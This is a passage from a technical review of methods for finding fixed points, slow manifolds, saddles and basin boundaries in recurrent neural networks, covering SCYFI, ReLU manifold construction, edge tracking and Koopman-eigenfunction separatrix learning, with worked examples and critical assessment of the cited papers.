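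The reanalysis finds two fixed points during the delay, a stable one and an unstable one with two unstable directions. A third-order model of the surface between them reveals another unstable point. Two trajectories lead from this point to the stable one in opposite directions around the circle, forming a closed invariant loop. Near the stable point, the state approaches the loop about 100 times faster than it moves along the loop. This difference makes the loop look like a ring attractor and lets it survive small changes to the network.

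The loop cannot hold an angle indefinitely, because every state on it except the unstable point eventually drifts to the same stable point. The network can perform the task only because this drift is slow compared with the delay.

A similar breakdown occurs in the rank-two networks of Beiran and colleagues. If the connection matrix has two equal eigenvalues greater than 1, the theory for infinitely large networks predicts a complete ring of fixed points. In a finite network, random differences between the weights make the eigenvalues unequal, and usually only two stable fixed points remain. They come in a pair because the equations have the same mirror symmetry as the flip-flop. The memory network also has constant inputs and biases, which break this symmetry, so it can have just one stable fixed point.

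Marraffa and colleagues suggest that all networks trained on short-term memory share this mechanism. That is too broad a conclusion from one network, since the studies in the previous section also found limit cycles and rings with many attractors.

### What the fit requires

The method needs the approximate location of at least one fixed point, so it depends on a search such as minimising the speed function. It cannot start from a ghost, because a ghost is not a fixed point.

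The analyst must also choose the dimension of the manifold. Marraffa and colleagues recommend looking for a large gap between the decay rates and keeping the directions on the slow side of it. This works well for their three examples, which need one or two dimensions. How far a larger network can be reduced depends on its task, although they call the potential "virtually unlimited". A classifier that accumulates evidence for ten independent classes needs nine slow dimensions, so a fifth-order polynomial model of it has 2,001 coefficients per equation.

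A higher polynomial order does not always improve the model. In the rank-one example with c = 2, the equation dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ has attractors at ±1.915. Expanding it around the saddle to third order puts them at ±1.22, and expanding it to fifth order removes them. The expansion of tanh converges only for |κ| < π/2, or about 1.57, so adding terms cannot make it accurate at the attractors.

SSMLearn avoids this problem by fitting the polynomial to trajectories that cover a wider range. For example, a fifth-order polynomial with only odd powers can match the true velocity at κ = 0.7, 1.4 and 1.915. This polynomial has the correct attractors, and its unstable eigenvalue at the saddle is 0.93 instead of 1. But it has a false unstable point at κ = 2.25, beyond which it predicts that the state diverges. A fitted model is therefore reliable only where the trajectories provide data.

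The last restriction is on the input. Extensions of the theory allow slow changes and weak, bounded noise, in which case the fixed point becomes a trajectory and the manifold moves with it. Marraffa and colleagues demonstrate the noisy case for the decision network with its sensory inputs off. A text classifier would be much harder to describe this way because its input can change abruptly with every word.

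## ReLU networks whose saddles and manifolds can be constructed piece by piece

SSMLearn has to fit its models to trajectories, but networks built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs) allow a more direct calculation. A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because each unit is linear on either side of zero, a network of them divides state space into regions and is linear within each one.

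### One linear map for each region

A *piecewise-linear recurrent neural network* updates its state by

z(t+1) = Az(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + h

where A and W are matrices of weights and h is a constant vector. As long as no unit changes sign, max(0, z) equals Dz, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others. The update is then linear apart from the constant:

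z(t+1) = (A + WD)z(t) + h

Each pattern of signs has its own D and its own region, so M units give 2^M regions. Within a region the Jacobian is A + WD everywhere, and setting z(t+1) = z(t) gives a single candidate for a fixed point:

z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹h

This solution assumes a particular D. If the signs of z* do not match that D, z* lies in another region, where a different linear map applies. It is then called *virtual* and is not a fixed point of the network. If the inverse does not exist, the region has either no fixed point or a continuous set of them, such as the memory line of the two mutually inhibiting units in the section on slow points.

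A network with one unit shows why the check matters:

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(0, z(t)) + h

The slope is 0.5 for negative z and 1.5 for positive z. With h = −1, the equation for the negative region, z = 0.5z − 1, gives z = −2, and the equation for the positive region, z = 1.5z − 1, gives z = 2. Each solution lies in its own region, so both are fixed points. The one at −2 is stable and the one at 2 is unstable. States above 2 grow without limit. With h = +1, the equation for the negative region gives z = 2 and the one for the positive region gives z = −2. Each solution lies outside its own region, so both are virtual and the map has no fixed point.

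As h rises through zero, the two fixed points meet at the border z = 0 and vanish in a *border-collision bifurcation*. The slow point they leave behind delays the state much less than the ghosts described earlier. A state that starts at −1 takes 16 steps to pass 1 when h = 0.01 and 34 steps when h = 0.0001. In the smooth example, reducing the parameter by the same factor of 100 made the passage take ten times as long. The delay grows less here because the speed increases in proportion to the distance from the slow point, while in the smooth example it increases with the square of that distance.

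### Searching the regions

Solving for a fixed point this way requires no cut-off on speed, and saddles are no harder to find than attractors. If only a few units have ReLUs, an analyst can find every fixed point by solving the equation in each region. This is possible in *almost-linear* networks, where only P of the M units use a ReLU and the rest are linear. With P = 6 there are 64 regions, so solving 64 small linear problems gives all the fixed points.

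Larger networks and longer cycles need a search. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search algorithm called SCYFI. It picks a region at random, solves for the candidate and checks where the candidate lies. If the candidate is virtual, SCYFI next tries the region containing it. It continues until it finds a true fixed point or reaches a limit on attempts, then restarts from another random region.

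To find a cycle of k steps, SCYFI picks a sequence of k regions, combines their linear maps and solves for a state that returns to itself. The solution is a cycle of the network only if each state lies in its assumed region. For example, the map z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) − 2 max(0, z(t)) + 1 has slope 0.5 for negative z and −1.5 for positive z. Assuming one negative and one positive state gives −2/7 and 6/7, which have the assumed signs. The product of the slopes is −0.75, which has magnitude below 1, so the cycle is stable. With 10 units there are about a billion sequences of three regions, too many to try one by one for every network.

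In networks of two units, the median number of sequences SCYFI tried before it found a cycle grew linearly with k, whereas a random search without this rule needs exponentially many. Eisenmann and colleagues also tested larger networks that they had constructed to have a known fixed point. When the weights had sizes typical of trained networks, the number of regions searched grew roughly with the square of the number of units. In the easiest case it grew more slowly than the logarithm of that number, though the search budget in that case allowed up to a third of the runs to fail. These figures measure the effort needed to find one fixed point or cycle, not all of them.

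Each fixed point SCYFI returns is exact up to rounding error, but the list may be incomplete. In the one-unit map with h = −1, a search finds only −2 if it starts in the negative region and only 2 if it starts in the positive region. With h = +1, the search alternates between the two regions until it reaches the iteration limit.

Trying every region in turn guarantees a complete list of fixed points and takes less computation than random restarts. Enough random restarts will also eventually start a search in every region, but a 10-unit network, which has only 1,024 regions, needs about 4,700 restarts for a 99% chance of starting in one particular region. Even after that many, an average of about ten regions would never have been used as a starting point.

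Eisenmann and colleagues also prove that SCYFI needs at most linear time under certain conditions, including ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1. This condition excludes networks with saddles, which are the ones of most interest here. Under it, the map brings any two states closer together at every step, so the network has exactly one fixed point, an attractor that an analyst could find just by running the network. Of the 361 trained networks the team examined, over 95% had matrix norms between 1 and 3.

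The check used for the text classifiers, that the number of fixed points should be odd, does not automatically apply to ReLU networks. It requires the update to map a bounded region into itself, which these networks do not always do (the one-unit map, for example, has either two fixed points or none). *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts SCYFI to flows by replacing the fixed-point equation, and reports that most candidates are virtual in practice.

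### Bifurcations during training

Because SCYFI is fast, Eisenmann and colleagues could run it repeatedly during training and compare changes in the fixed points and cycles with jumps in the loss. They prove that the gradient of the loss becomes infinite at a *degenerate transcritical bifurcation*, where a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. For example, if the one-unit map with h = −1 has slope a instead of 0.5 for negative z, its stable point is at −1/(1 − a), which is −2 for a = 0.5 but −100 for a = 0.99. The derivative of this position with respect to a goes from −4 to −10,000, so a small training step can move the point a long way.

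A second theorem states that the gradient vanishes at a border-collision bifurcation. The proof shows this only for the weights that multiply the activity of the unit at the border, which is zero there. Other derivatives can remain nonzero. For example, in the one-unit map, the derivative of the stable point with respect to h stays at 2 right up to the collision.

In a demonstration with two adjustable parameters, the loss jumped when training crossed the bifurcation curves that SCYFI had found. A more realistic network, with a six-dimensional state and 20 ReLUs, was trained on the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. After training, it had a stable 39-step cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spikes. During training, it was already producing similar spikes when it went through a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. Its state then diverged and the loss rose steeply.

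*Generalized teacher forcing* reduces this risk. During training, it replaces each state with a weighted average of the network's own state (weight 1 − α) and one inferred from the data (weight α). This multiplies the Jacobian by 1 − α. If r = ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ is greater than 1, any α above 1 − 1/r rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation; for r = 2, this means any α above 0.5. In an example with 10 units, α = 0.1 was enough to give a smooth loss curve, although the theorem covers that value only if r is below about 1.11. The guarantee applies only to the network under forcing, because when it runs freely, α is zero and the Jacobian has its original eigenvalues.

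### Extending a manifold from region to region

Finding a saddle does not yet give the boundary that passes through it. In 2025, Eisenmann and colleagues published an algorithm that starts from a saddle found by SCYFI and constructs its stable and unstable manifolds. A network of two units illustrates the steps:

z₁(t+1) = 0.5z₁ + max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) − 2

z₂(t+1) = 0.5z₂ + 0.5

It has an attractor at (−2, 1) and a saddle at (2, 1), where the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5.

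The first step is to find the eigenvectors at the saddle, where the stable ones span the stable manifold and the unstable ones span the unstable manifold. Both manifolds are flat throughout the saddle's region because the map is linear there. In the example, the stable eigenvector is (1, −1), so the stable manifold is the line z₁ = 3 − z₂. This line is the boundary itself as far as the border at (3, 0), whereas in the smooth system of the first section such a line was only tangent to the boundary.

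To continue past the border, the algorithm samples points on this piece and maps them into neighbouring regions, forwards for the unstable manifold and backwards for the stable one. The state (2.5, 0.5) on the line has the predecessor (3, 0), and (2.75, 0.25) has the predecessor (3.167, −0.5), which is on the other side of the border.

A backward step requires knowing which region the earlier state was in. The program first tries the region of the present state, solving for the predecessor and running the network one step forward to check it. If the result is wrong, the program tries the region containing the incorrect predecessor. It then tries regions that have worked before, followed by sign patterns that differ in one unit, then two, and so on.

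The third step fits a surface to the points that arrive in each new region. A flat piece of dimension d needs d + 1 points, and principal component analysis (PCA) gives its directions. If the new region's Jacobian has complex eigenvalues or too few eigenvectors, the program treats the piece as curved and uses kernel PCA, which can describe curved surfaces. In the example, the two predecessors give the line z₁ = 3 − z₂/3.

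The algorithm then samples points on the new pieces and repeats the process until it reaches no new regions or completes a set number of rounds.

The construction is strictly analytical only in the saddle's own region, although Eisenmann and colleagues describe it as analytical within each region. In other regions, a single flat piece may not be enough, even if all the eigenvalues are real. In the example, one more backward step maps the kink at (3, 0) to (3.333, −1), inside the region the algorithm has just fitted. Below that point, the true boundary is z₁ = 3.222 − z₂/9. At z₂ = −3 this gives z₁ = 3.556, whereas extending the first fitted line gives z₁ = 4. The extended line would therefore place a state at (3.8, −3) in the attractor's basin, but the network carries that state off to infinity.

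The appendix to the 2025 paper gives the cause, which is that every image of a fold in a manifold is also a fold. Each step of the map turns flat pieces into flat pieces, so an apparent curve is a chain of short facets. The paper also offers a slower fallback method that follows many more points and sorts those in each region into separate segments. This method can represent several pieces per region if the points are dense enough to tell the pieces apart.

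### The constructed boundaries

Eisenmann and colleagues checked the results directly in two dimensions, starting with piecewise-linear maps that have a known inverse. For maps with a single saddle, points iterated forwards or backwards fell on the constructed manifolds. With other parameters, the maps had a stable fixed point and a saddle cycle of three or four steps. The cycle's stable manifold matched the edge of the fixed point's basin, which they mapped separately by running the network from a grid of starting states.

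In higher dimensions, checking a constructed manifold requires a numerical score. A point on the stable manifold should approach the saddle when the network runs forwards, and a point on the unstable manifold should approach it when the network runs backwards. For each sampled point, the researchers divide the smallest squared distance it reaches from the saddle by its initial squared distance. The score is the share of random points whose ratio is higher than that of every sampled point on the manifold, minus the median ratio on the manifold, so a perfect score is 1.

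| System | State dimensions | ReLUs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test map | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 10 | 0.97 |
| Two-choice decision model | 15 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 20 | 0.78 |
| Cortical neuron | 25 | 6 | 0.76 |

The Duffing oscillator is a damped system that can come to rest at either of two points. The network trained on it reproduces both points, and the stable manifold of the saddle between them correctly separates trajectories of the original system.

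The decision network, trained on a model in which two groups of neurons compete, has one attractor for each choice and a saddle between them. The shortest distances from the attractors to the boundary between their basins are about 0.34 and 0.32, and Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that the two choices have about equal weight. This inference is loose because the distance to the nearest point of a boundary does not measure the size of a basin, and inputs may push the state in quite different directions.

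For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection with a chaotic attractor, the researchers compared the network's manifolds with those of the original equations. They look alike, although the network was trained only on data from the attractor and the stable manifold extends far beyond it. The lower score comes partly from a median ratio of 0.12, which means that a typical point on the constructed manifold, at its closest, was still about a third of its initial distance from the saddle.

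The neuron network was trained on recordings of membrane voltage. It has a stable 38-step cycle for repeated spiking and a stable fixed point for rest, separated by the 24-dimensional stable manifold of a saddle. This boundary comes within about 1.2 of the resting state and 2.3 of the cycle, so a smaller disturbance can start the spiking than can stop it, if it acts in the most effective direction. This describes the fitted network, and the neuron itself may work differently. The score of 0.76 means that about a quarter of random points came as close to the saddle, relative to where they started, as the worst point on the manifold. The authors attribute such problems to stable eigenvalues close to 1, which slow the approach to the saddle and give rounding errors more time to grow.

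A high score also doesn't show that the algorithm found the whole boundary, because the score is computed only from points on the constructed pieces.

### When crossing manifolds imply chaos

The two manifolds of a saddle can meet away from the saddle, at a state called a *homoclinic point*. The trajectory of this point leads away from the saddle and eventually back to it. If the manifolds cross there at an angle, so that their directions together span the whole state space, the crossing is *transversal*, and the Smale–Birkhoff theorem guarantees chaos. Near the crossing there is then a set of states that the map repeatedly stretches and folds. This set contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and neighbouring trajectories in it separate exponentially. For the theorem to apply to a piecewise-linear map, the trajectory of the homoclinic point must also avoid the borders, where the map has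 no derivative.

Eisenmann and colleagues state the result without requiring a transversal crossing, but it can fail without one. An undamped Duffing oscillator that swings away from its saddle returns to it along a closed loop. The map that advances the oscillator's state by one time unit has stable and unstable manifolds that coincide along this loop. Every state on the loop except the saddle is therefore homoclinic, but the motion is regular.

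Their main example satisfies the condition, which can be checked by hand from the example's parameters. It is a two-dimensional map with one ReLU. The only fixed point is a saddle at about (−0.288, −0.165), with eigenvalues of −0.19 and −1.43. The unstable manifold runs from the saddle into the other region, folds back and crosses the stable manifold at about (−0.417, −0.502), almost at a right angle. The theorem guarantees only that a chaotic set exists, not that it attracts other trajectories. Eisenmann and colleagues show by simulation that the set does belong to an attractor in this map.

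A path from one saddle to another, a *heteroclinic* connection, is weaker evidence of chaos. It leads to chaos only if transversal connections return to the first saddle, although the paper claims that chaos is inevitable. For example, the three independent one-bit memories in the flip-flop section have transversal paths from their index-2 points to their index-1 saddles but are not chaotic.

A path from a saddle to an attractor does not imply chaos. Every bistable system with a saddle between its two attractors has such paths, and no trajectory returns from the attractor to the saddle.

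The distinction matters for the paper's last example, an almost-linear network with 80 state dimensions and four ReLUs, trained on a human electrocardiogram. The algorithm found one heteroclinic intersection, accurate to about 10⁻¹⁰. Eisenmann and colleagues take this as confirmation of chaos, but a heteroclinic intersection does not confirm chaos without a connection back. Their separate evidence is the network's largest *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, which was 0.0074 per step. This small positive value suggests weak chaos in the fitted network.

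### What limits the construction

Stepping backward requires an invertible map. The one-unit map with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 is invertible, but the map with the two-step cycle is not, because its slopes have opposite signs, so both −1 and 1/3 lead to 0.5. In more dimensions, the determinants of the Jacobians in neighbouring regions should have the same sign. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore add a penalty for negative determinants during training. Applying it to only 1% of the regions, chosen from those that trajectories visit, made the map almost fully invertible in tests with up to 50 dimensions. The penalty hardly affected accuracy on the Lorenz system, and it sped up training on a damped oscillator. An analyst given a finished network cannot add this penalty without changing the network.

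The number of regions is a second limit, since it can double with each added ReLU. Running times hardly increased when the researchers kept to the regions that contain data. This shortcut is less suitable for basin boundaries, because recorded trajectories may stay mostly near attractors and seldom approach the boundary.

Sampling can also fail when the dynamics are much faster in some directions than in others, because the sampled points spread along the fast directions and cover little of the slow ones. The algorithm compensates by adjusting how far it samples in each direction, which adds another setting to choose. In chaotic systems, manifolds may fold infinitely often, and then no finite set of flat or curved pieces can reproduce them. The algorithm also cannot find a boundary if SCYFI missed the saddle it belongs to.

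### Using fixed points to remove nonlinear units

The number of ReLUs determines the number of regions, so a network with fewer ReLUs is easier to analyze, but it can be harder to train. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) first train an almost-linear network with more ReLUs than it needs, then use its fixed points to decide which ReLUs to remove.

The method relies on the fact that a region contains at most one fixed point if I − A − WD is invertible. A network with Q fixed points therefore needs at least Q regions, which requires at least ⌈log₂Q⌉ ReLUs. Three independent one-bit memories, for example, have 27 fixed points and so need at least five ReLUs.

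Replacing a ReLU with a linear unit removes its border and merges the regions on either side. Tamura and Tanaka try such replacements one after another and abandon any sequence that would merge two visited regions with different fixed points. For a network with 10 ReLUs, listing the permitted reductions took a median of 0.2 seconds. They then retrain each selected smaller network, starting from the large network's weights. Over 200 training steps or epochs, they gradually turn the chosen ReLUs into linear units while the large network serves as a teacher.

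The table compares how often direct training and reduction produced a successful minimal network on four chaotic systems and the flip-flop task, with 30 large networks for each. The Chua systems have chaotic attractors with several scrolls, and the Dadras system has one with four wings.

| Task | Fixed points in the target | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
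| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras, 4 wings | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Flip-flop, 2 bits | 9 (reference grid) | 48% | 92% |
| Flip-flop, 3 bits | 27 (reference grid) | 29% | 78% |

Reduction requires training a large network first, but Tamura and Tanaka estimate that on four of the tasks it still needed only a quarter to two-fifths as much computation as direct search to reach a first success. A network can have the right number of fixed points but in the wrong positions. The retrained networks recovered about 99% of the positions for the three-scroll Chua system but only 22% for the Dadras system, where even the large networks misplaced many fixed points.

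In the flip-flop networks, the attractors that hold the memories were always in the expected places, but many of the expected saddles were missing. Successful reduced networks had 55% of them in the two-bit task and 41% in the three-bit task, compared with 37% and 28% in the large networks. The expected positions come from a regular grid that treats the bits as independent memories. Sussillo and Barak's network had more index-1 saddles than such a grid and still performed the task, so a missing grid saddle is not necessarily a fault.

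The reduction protects only fixed points in regions that the recorded trajectories visit. A trajectory can switch between two memories without entering the region that contains the saddle, especially if a strong pulse carries it well past the boundary. Merging that region with another could then move or remove the saddle without violating the rule. In a network with 10 ReLUs, solving for the fixed points in all 1,024 regions before and after the reduction would show whether the saddle had moved or disappeared.

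## Finding the boundary between two outcomes

The construction for ReLU networks extends a boundary outwards from its saddle, one linear region at a time. In a smooth network the saddle gives only a flat surface tangent to the boundary, as in the first section. Another system of two variables shows what this means for predicting the effect of a push:

dx/dt = x − x³ + 4y

dy/dt = −y

It has attractors at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a saddle of index 1 at the origin. The variable y decays to zero by itself, but it drives x to the right while it is positive. The stable eigenvector at the saddle gives the line x = −2y, which suggests that a state at the left attractor will switch to the right one if an input raises y by more than 0.5. The true boundary bends away from this line, and a rise of 0.402 is enough. An analyst using only the line would therefore wrongly predict that a rise of 0.45 has no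 lasting effect.

### Bisection

The simplest way to find the boundary is *bisection*. The analyst chooses two states that end at different attractors, runs the network from their midpoint, replaces the state that had the same outcome with the midpoint, and repeats. In the example, leaving y unchanged keeps the state at the left attractor, and raising y by 1 makes the state switch. Six runs narrow the threshold to between 0.391 and 0.406, and ten more shrink this interval by a factor of about 1,000. The runs also get longer, because each halving of the distance to the boundary adds (ln 2)/λ, here 0.69 time units, to the time spent near the saddle.

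Bisection finds only one crossing per line, even if the line crosses the boundary several times. *Rayleigh-Benard convection with phase changes in a Galerkin model* (2011) reduces the risk of missing crossings by first running a model of moist air from 65 evenly spaced points between its two attractors. The straight line between two attractors can also be a poor choice. In the example, mirror symmetry puts the line's midpoint on the saddle, so bisection finds only the point that the fixed-point search already found.

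The larger problem is covering the whole boundary. A 64-unit network's boundary has 63 dimensions, so a grid with ten lines per dimension would need 10⁶³ bisections.

### Following the boundary to a saddle

*Edge tracking* extends bisection from a single point to a path along the boundary. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (2025), a study of ocean currents, sets out the steps:

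1. Bisect until two states with different outcomes are less than a small distance ε₁ apart.
2. Run both states forwards until they are a larger distance ε₂ apart.
3. Bisect between their new positions and repeat.

The two states stay on opposite sides of the boundary, so their paths approximate a trajectory on it. Near the saddle in the example, a pair that starts 10⁻⁶ apart takes about 6.9 time units to separate to 10⁻³, and halving the distance ten times then brings it back below 10⁻⁶. According to *Dynamical landscape of transitional pipe flow* (2021), the procedure in effect suppresses motion in the unstable direction and leaves motion in all other directions unchanged. An index-1 saddle has only one unstable direction, so it attracts the pair once bisection suppresses motion in that direction.

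Researchers who study fluids and climate call the set that attracts states within the boundary an *edge state*. It can be a fixed point, but in the convection model it is a periodic orbit. The method only requires running the system, so it is practical for very large models. *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (2026) bisects by averaging two saved states of an ocean model.

In *Basin Metamorphosis in Coupled Phase Oscillators*, Yan, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) applied edge tracking to a ring of five oscillators with three attractors. They started from many pairs of states, and every path ended at one of three saddles. A boundary can therefore contain several saddles, as in the flip-flop, and each path finds only one. Edge tracking would also normally miss the index-2 points that appear to be absent from the flip-flop's list, because these points repel states even within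 the boundary.

The analyst must be able to tell which side of the boundary each run is on. This is easy when the attractors are known fixed points, but takes a lot of computation when the network approaches them slowly. *The edge as a Lagrangian Coherent Structure in a high-dimensional state space* (2020) notes that bisection can fail if no measurable quantity distinguishes the two outcomes. It proposes choosing the states from which neighbouring trajectories separate fastest over a fixed time, which does not require waiting for an outcome.

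### A function that is zero on the boundary

Edge tracking yields paths, but predicting the effect of an arbitrary push requires knowing which side of the boundary any given state is on. Dabholkar and Barak therefore look for a function ψ of the state that is zero on the boundary and has opposite signs on either side.

They start from the inverse of the time a trajectory takes to reach an attractor, which goes to zero at the boundary. To obtain a smoother function with the same property, they require ψ to grow exponentially along every trajectory:

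ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0))e^(λt), with λ > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to time, and applying the chain rule on the left, gives

∇ψ·F = λψ

where F is the velocity and ∇ψ the gradient of ψ. A function that satisfies this equation is a *Koopman eigenfunction* with eigenvalue λ, after Bernard Koopman, who in 1931 proposed studying a dynamical system through functions of its state. If a positive ψ takes a time T to reach 1, its starting value must have been e^(−λT), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

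ψ is zero at any boundary state that moves towards the saddle. If it were nonzero there, its size would grow exponentially forever along the trajectory, but ψ is continuous at the saddle and so must approach a finite value. By the same argument, ψ must become infinite at a basin's attractor unless it is zero throughout the basin.

Dabholkar and Barak illustrate this with dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at −1 and 1 and an unstable point at 0. Their solution for λ = 1 is

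ψ = x/√|1 − x²|

For x between −1 and 1, the derivative of ψ is (1 − x²)^(−3/2). Multiplying this by the velocity x(1 − x²) gives x(1 − x²)^(−1/2), which is ψ again, as the equation requires. Outside this interval the derivative is −(x² − 1)^(−3/2), and the product is again ψ. The function is zero only at the unstable point and infinite at both attractors. It also gives the time a trajectory takes to move between two points. Moving from x = 0.1, where ψ is about 0.1, to x = 0.71, where ψ is 1, takes about ln 10, or 2.3 time units.

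Most earlier work with Koopman eigenfunctions used negative eigenvalues, which reverse the pattern. In this example, 1/ψ has eigenvalue −1, is zero at the attractors and becomes infinite at the boundary. *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (2026) describes the same divergence for an oscillator with two attractors, and *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (2026) characterises a basin as the largest set on which its attractor's eigenfunctions are smooth. A positive eigenvalue is more convenient for locating the boundary because a program can search for a zero more easily than for an infinity.

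### Training the function

Few systems have a solution that one can write down, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second neural network to approximate ψ. It takes a state of the recurrent network as input and outputs one number. For most systems it has 20 layers of 400 units. At randomly sampled states, the program calculates ∇ψ by automatic differentiation and reduces the mean of

(∇ψ·F − λψ)²

This requires the velocity at each sampled state but no simulated trajectories.

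The function ψ = 0 satisfies the equation but is useless. The program could also reduce the loss by a factor of 10,000 just by making ψ 100 times smaller. Dabholkar and Barak therefore divide the loss by a second version of the loss, in which λψ is evaluated at a different, randomly chosen state. Rescaling ψ changes both versions by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A constant function gives a ratio of 1, while a correct solution that varies between states gives 0.

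Other unwanted solutions remain, because the argument above shows that ψ is zero on the boundary, but not that it is nonzero everywhere else.

The first problem is that ψ can vanish over a whole basin. In the one-dimensional example, ψ still satisfies the equation in both basins if we set it to zero for all negative x and keep the original formula for positive x. More generally, multiplying a solution by a different constant in each basin gives another solution. To discourage this, Dabholkar and Barak add a *balance term*, the squared mean of ψ divided by its variance. The term is 0 for a function that equals 1 at half of the sampled states and −1 at the other half. It is 1 for a function that equals 1 at half of the states and 0 at the rest.

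The second problem arises when a network has several boundaries. Take two independent one-bit memories, with boundaries at x = 0 and y = 0. If A(x) and B(y) are solutions for the separate memories with eigenvalue 1, then

ψ = A(x)^μ B(y)^(1−μ)

also has eigenvalue 1 for any number μ. With μ = 1, ψ is zero only on the boundary at x = 0, and with μ = 0 only on the one at y = 0. Dabholkar and Barak saw both problems when they trained several functions for a two-unit GRU without the balance term.

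To address the second problem, they find a point on each boundary by bisection, sample states around these points at several distances, and train several functions with different samples. They then combine the functions by a geometric mean, which is zero wherever any of them is zero. The combined function shows where all the boundaries are, but its sign no longer identifies the basin. In the example of two memories, AB is positive when both bits are positive and when both are negative, so an analyst should also keep the separate functions.

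A third kind of false solution follows from the same algebra. Suppose dx/dt = x − x³ and dy/dt = −y. The function x²y/|1 − x²| satisfies the equation with λ = 1, but it changes sign at y = 0, which is not a boundary between basins. If the samples are symmetric, the function is positive and negative equally often, so the balance term does not exclude it. The safest check is to run the network from states on both sides of the predicted boundary.

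### Tests from two units to 668

Dabholkar and Barak first tested the method on systems whose whole state space they could draw. For both a damped oscillator with two resting states and a two-unit GRU trained as a one-bit flip-flop, the zero contour of ψ followed the true boundary. A three-unit GRU trained on a two-bit flip-flop had four attractors, and two learned functions each captured one of the boundaries.

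The fourth test used an ecological model with 11 variables that describes gut bacteria in mice with a *Clostridioides difficile* infection. The model has five attractors, and the researchers studied two of them, one healthy and one diseased. They trained ψ in all 11 dimensions, then compared it with simulations in the plane through those two states and the origin. The two boundary curves aligned well, although a plane covers only a small part of a ten-dimensional boundary.

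Another system tests a case where fixed-point analysis has nothing to find. The state circles the origin at constant speed while its distance r from the origin obeys

dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³

The system has stable cycles at r = 1 and r = 3, and an unstable cycle at r = 2 forms the boundary between them. This boundary contains no fixed points, so minimising q cannot locate it. The learned function was correctly zero at r = 2. Replacing x with r − 2 in the earlier formula gives the exact solution, so the system tests the geometry more than it tests difficult dynamics.

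For a 64-unit network trained on a one-bit flip-flop, the researchers found one boundary point by bisection and sampled states around it. They then drew random smooth curves from one attractor to the other through the 64-dimensional state space. Each curve must cross the boundary, so they ran the network from 100 points along each one to find the true crossing, which was close to the point where ψ was zero.

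This is good evidence for the part of the boundary between the attractors, where the curves cross it, but an input could push the state across a different part. Comparing ψ with the flat surface tangent to the boundary at the saddle would also help. If the flat surface predicted the crossings equally well, learning ψ would add little for this network.

The infinite values at the attractors are hard for a neural network to approximate. A later explanation of the method, UniReps' *Separatrix Locator*, replaces the equation with

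∇ψ·F = λ(ψ − ψ³)

Its solutions are the old solutions ψ transformed to ψ/√(1 + ψ²), which keeps the zeros in place and limits the values to between −1 and 1. In the one-dimensional example, the new function between the attractors is simply x. The constants 1 and −1 now also satisfy the equation, but the balance term excludes them.

UniReps reports a test of this version on a published 668-unit network that other researchers had trained to reproduce recordings from mouse motor cortex. The predicted crossings again agreed closely with those found by bisection along random curves.

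### The shortest push across the boundary

Once ψ is known, a program can search for the smallest push that changes the outcome. Starting from a state x₀, Dabholkar and Barak minimise

|ψ(x)| + γ|x − x₀|²

The first term draws the search towards the boundary and the second keeps it close to x₀. The weight γ must be small enough that the minimum lies close to the boundary. If ψ = x, x₀ = 1 and γ = 1, for example, the minimum is at x = 0.5, halfway to the boundary. A push has to go slightly beyond the boundary to change the outcome.

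The shortest push across the boundary need not point at the target attractor. In the system at the start of this section, a push from the left attractor straight towards the right one has to reach the saddle, a distance of 1. The nearest point on the boundary, at about (−0.89, 0.37), is 0.39 away, in a direction about 74 degrees from that of the right attractor. A push in this direction mainly raises y, which then drives x across to the right as y decays.

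The difference comes from the left and right eigenvectors of the unstable eigenvalue. Close to a saddle, the boundary is perpendicular to the left eigenvector ℓ, so the shortest push across it is along ℓ, but trajectories leave for the attractors along the right eigenvector r. In this system ℓ is (1, 2) and r is (1, 0), so a push along r must be √5, or about 2.2, times as long as one along ℓ. The left eigenvector plays the same role here as the selection vector in the decision network.

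In the three-unit GRU, a push aimed using ψ switched the memory, while a push of the same size towards the target attractor did not. In the 64-unit and 668-unit networks, the pushes found using ψ were shorter than those aimed at the target attractor or at random points on the boundary. The comparison with the target attractor is more informative because a random boundary point is unlikely to be close to the starting state.

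The intended application is optogenetics, the use of light to activate or silence neurons. Slides by Dabholkar and Barak pose the problem as an instantaneous pulse to neurons the experimenter chooses. Limiting the push to those neurons can matter a great deal. If the experimenter could change only x in the two-variable system, the shortest push from the left attractor would again have length 1. The method predicts what a push does to the fitted network, but only an experiment can show whether the animal's brain responds the same way.

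### What the learned boundary depends on

Dabholkar and Barak do not guarantee that a small error in the equation means a small error in the boundary's position. The result also depends on where they sample, because nothing constrains ψ far from the samples. They find the first boundary points by bisection, which relies on a list of attractors, so an attractor missing from the list can leave part of the boundary unsampled. Sampling evenly is difficult in high dimensions. If each of 64 coordinates varies around a boundary point with a standard deviation σ, nearly all samples lie about 8σ from the point, so using a single σ leaves the region close to it almost unsampled.

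The choice of λ also affects how well training converges, although in principle any positive λ gives the same boundary, because raising ψ to a power α multiplies its eigenvalue by α without moving its zeros. Dabholkar and Barak used λ = 1 for the systems with one or two variables, 0.2 for the three-unit GRU, and 0.1 for the ecological model and the 64-unit network.

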